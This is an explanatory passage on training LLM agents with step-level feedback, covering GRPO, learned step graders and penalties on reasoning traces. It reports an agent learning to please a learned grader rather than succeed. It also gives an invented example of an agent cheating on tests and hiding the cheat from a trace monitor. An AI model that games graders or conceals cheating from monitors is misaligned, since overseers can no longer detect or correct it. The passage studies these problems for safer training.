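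Potential-based bonuses also have no effect in standard GRPO. It adds up each episode's rewards before comparing episodes, and the bonuses add the same amount to every episode in the group, so subtracting the group's average removes them. They can help an algorithm that uses the reward still to come after each turn. Without a discount, that reward is R − Φ(sₜ), the final score minus the potential at turn t, so the potential acts as a baseline. The bonuses work like a value model if the potential equals the agent's chance of success, but they mostly add noise if it estimates that chance poorly.

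TRACE's credits resemble these bonuses, with log(d₀ / dₖ) as the potential. But TRACE doesn't set the potential back to zero at the end, and it credits each call with the next few changes instead of everything that follows. The guarantee doesn't cover it, so training has to rely on the final score to keep the agent working toward the intended goal.

### Grading the steps themselves

Many useful steps don't change anything measurable. If the invoice agent reads the tax file and draws the right conclusion, for example, no file has changed. To reward such a step, someone or something has to judge it.

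Early work on finer feedback dealt mainly with mathematics. Besides the 2022 comparison by Uesato and colleagues, Tao and colleagues cite *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) as an example of process supervision, which is feedback on reasoning steps. They warn that labels are costly and that a trained grader's scores may diverge from the correctness of the final answer.

DeepSeek decided against learned graders for R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, show what this can look like in an agent. They trained a grader with three billion parameters to score every step between −1 and 1. It learned from recorded episodes, by minimising the squared difference between the sum of its step scores and the actual result:

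(r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂_T − R)²

Here r̂ₜ is the grader's score for step t. Nobody had to label any steps. The researchers then used GRPO to train an agent in WebShop on these scores alone. Its success rate rose at first and then fell, while the scores from the grader kept climbing. The agent had learned to please the grader instead of finding the right product. (GRPO added up the step scores in each episode, so this was a test of the grader, not of credit for single turns.)

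Even a mostly accurate grader can be exploited. If it wrongly marks down 5% of good turns at random, an episode of 50 good turns has a 92% chance of at least one undeserved penalty. Random errors average out over many episodes. But if the grader consistently overrates some kind of step, such as a long statement about being careful, training will make that kind of step more common.

RSPO uses the grader's step scores to guide exploration, but trains the main agent only on real results from the verifier. A copy of the agent trains on the step scores for three updates and then attempts some tasks. The software replaces the grader's scores for these attempts with the verifier's results and stores the attempts. Seven-eighths of the main agent's training data comes from its own attempts, and one-eighth comes from the most successful stored ones.

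With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised GRPO's success from 69.0% to 74.7% in ALFWorld and from 65.1% to 70.6% in WebShop. When the copy trained on final results instead of step scores, success in WebShop was 64.1%, so the grader seems to have helped. However, in most of these comparisons, results for the same method varied by around 4 to 7 points between the three training runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

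Graders have become much stronger since R1, but Zhu and colleagues got inconsistent results even with GPT-5.6 Sol rating single actions. The way researchers use step scores has changed more clearly. GiGPO, TRACE and RSPO all keep the checked result in training and use finer signals to distribute credit or find better attempts. A mistake in the finer signal can still mislead the agent, but the final score helps counteract it.

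### Penalising what the model writes while thinking

A grader could also read the reasoning trace and penalise signs of confusion or cheating. This is riskier than grading actions, because the model can change what it writes without changing what it does.

Suppose the invoice agent sometimes cheats by correcting only the three invoices that the tests cover. In some of these attempts, its trace says so. The developers set the score to 0 whenever the trace admits the cheat. In this invented example, training removes the attempts that score 0 and leaves the others in their original proportions:

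| What the agent does | Before training | After training on the tests alone | After training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the fault | 20% | 33% | 67% |
| Cheats and says so | 30% | 50% | 0% |
| Cheats without saying so | 10% | 17% | 33% |
| Fails the tests | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty halves total cheating, from 67% to 33%, but doubles the amount that doesn't show in the trace. A monitor that reads traces would have caught three-quarters of the cheats before training. With the penalty, it would catch none, and the developers might conclude that the agent had stopped cheating. Testing the repair on invoices the agent can't predict would penalise cheating equally whether or not it shows in the trace.

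The same applies to disorder. If Anthropic had penalised visible wavering in the triangle problem, the model might have learned to trust its own derivation. It might equally have learned to write 48 without mentioning that it had derived 24, since the faulty answer key rewarded 48 either way. In that case, the trace would look more coherent but no longer contain evidence that something was wrong. This is a reason to keep graders from seeing the reasoning trace, as some developers do, even though a trace that no one grades may stay messy.

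### Whether finer feedback made agents less disorderly

Success rates can't show whether finer feedback makes agents less erratic, because an agent can succeed more often and still take needless steps. *RLVMR* and *DeLoop* measured redundant actions or loops directly and found fewer of them when agents received feedback on single actions. The studies of GiGPO and RSPO offer only indirect evidence, and their interpretations of it conflict.

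Feng and colleagues tracked how many times the agent visited each state across a group of eight episodes in ALFWorld. Early in training, 5.6% of states were visited 50 times or more, a sign of loops. This fell to 3.1% by the 75th update. By the 140th, most states were visited six to eight times. They take this to mean that all eight episodes were following much the same path and that the agent had therefore learned a coherent policy. But they didn't publish the same counts for GRPO. An agent trained only on final results might also have stopped looping, as the agents in *Don't Mask the Environment* did.

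Liu and colleagues did compare RSPO with GRPO. They counted visits to identical states at three points in training:

| Training step | GRPO | RSPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,011 | 917 |
| 100 | 1,084 | 889 |
| 145 | 1,167 | 623 |

They read the higher count as a sign that the GRPO agent was stuck or repeating itself. That may be right, but the count could also reflect the kind of consistency that Feng and colleagues welcomed. Eight visits to a state can come from eight episodes that each pass through it once on a good route, or from one episode that visits it eight times. A less successful agent also tends to take more turns per episode, so it has more chances to revisit a state.

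Counting only the returns within an episode would separate these cases. It would be better still to leave out returns that followed new information, such as a failed test. Researchers could often do this with data they already have. For example, Tao and colleagues' software recorded repeated queries and reopened documents, but their comparisons of TRACE with GRPO cover only scores and episode length. Fang and colleagues describe one tidy 11-step episode by a ProxMO agent, but they contrast it with a failed attempt by GPT-4o, not with an agent trained on the final score alone. The evidence therefore shows that TRACE and ProxMO get better results than outcome-only training, but not whether their agents also take fewer pointless steps.
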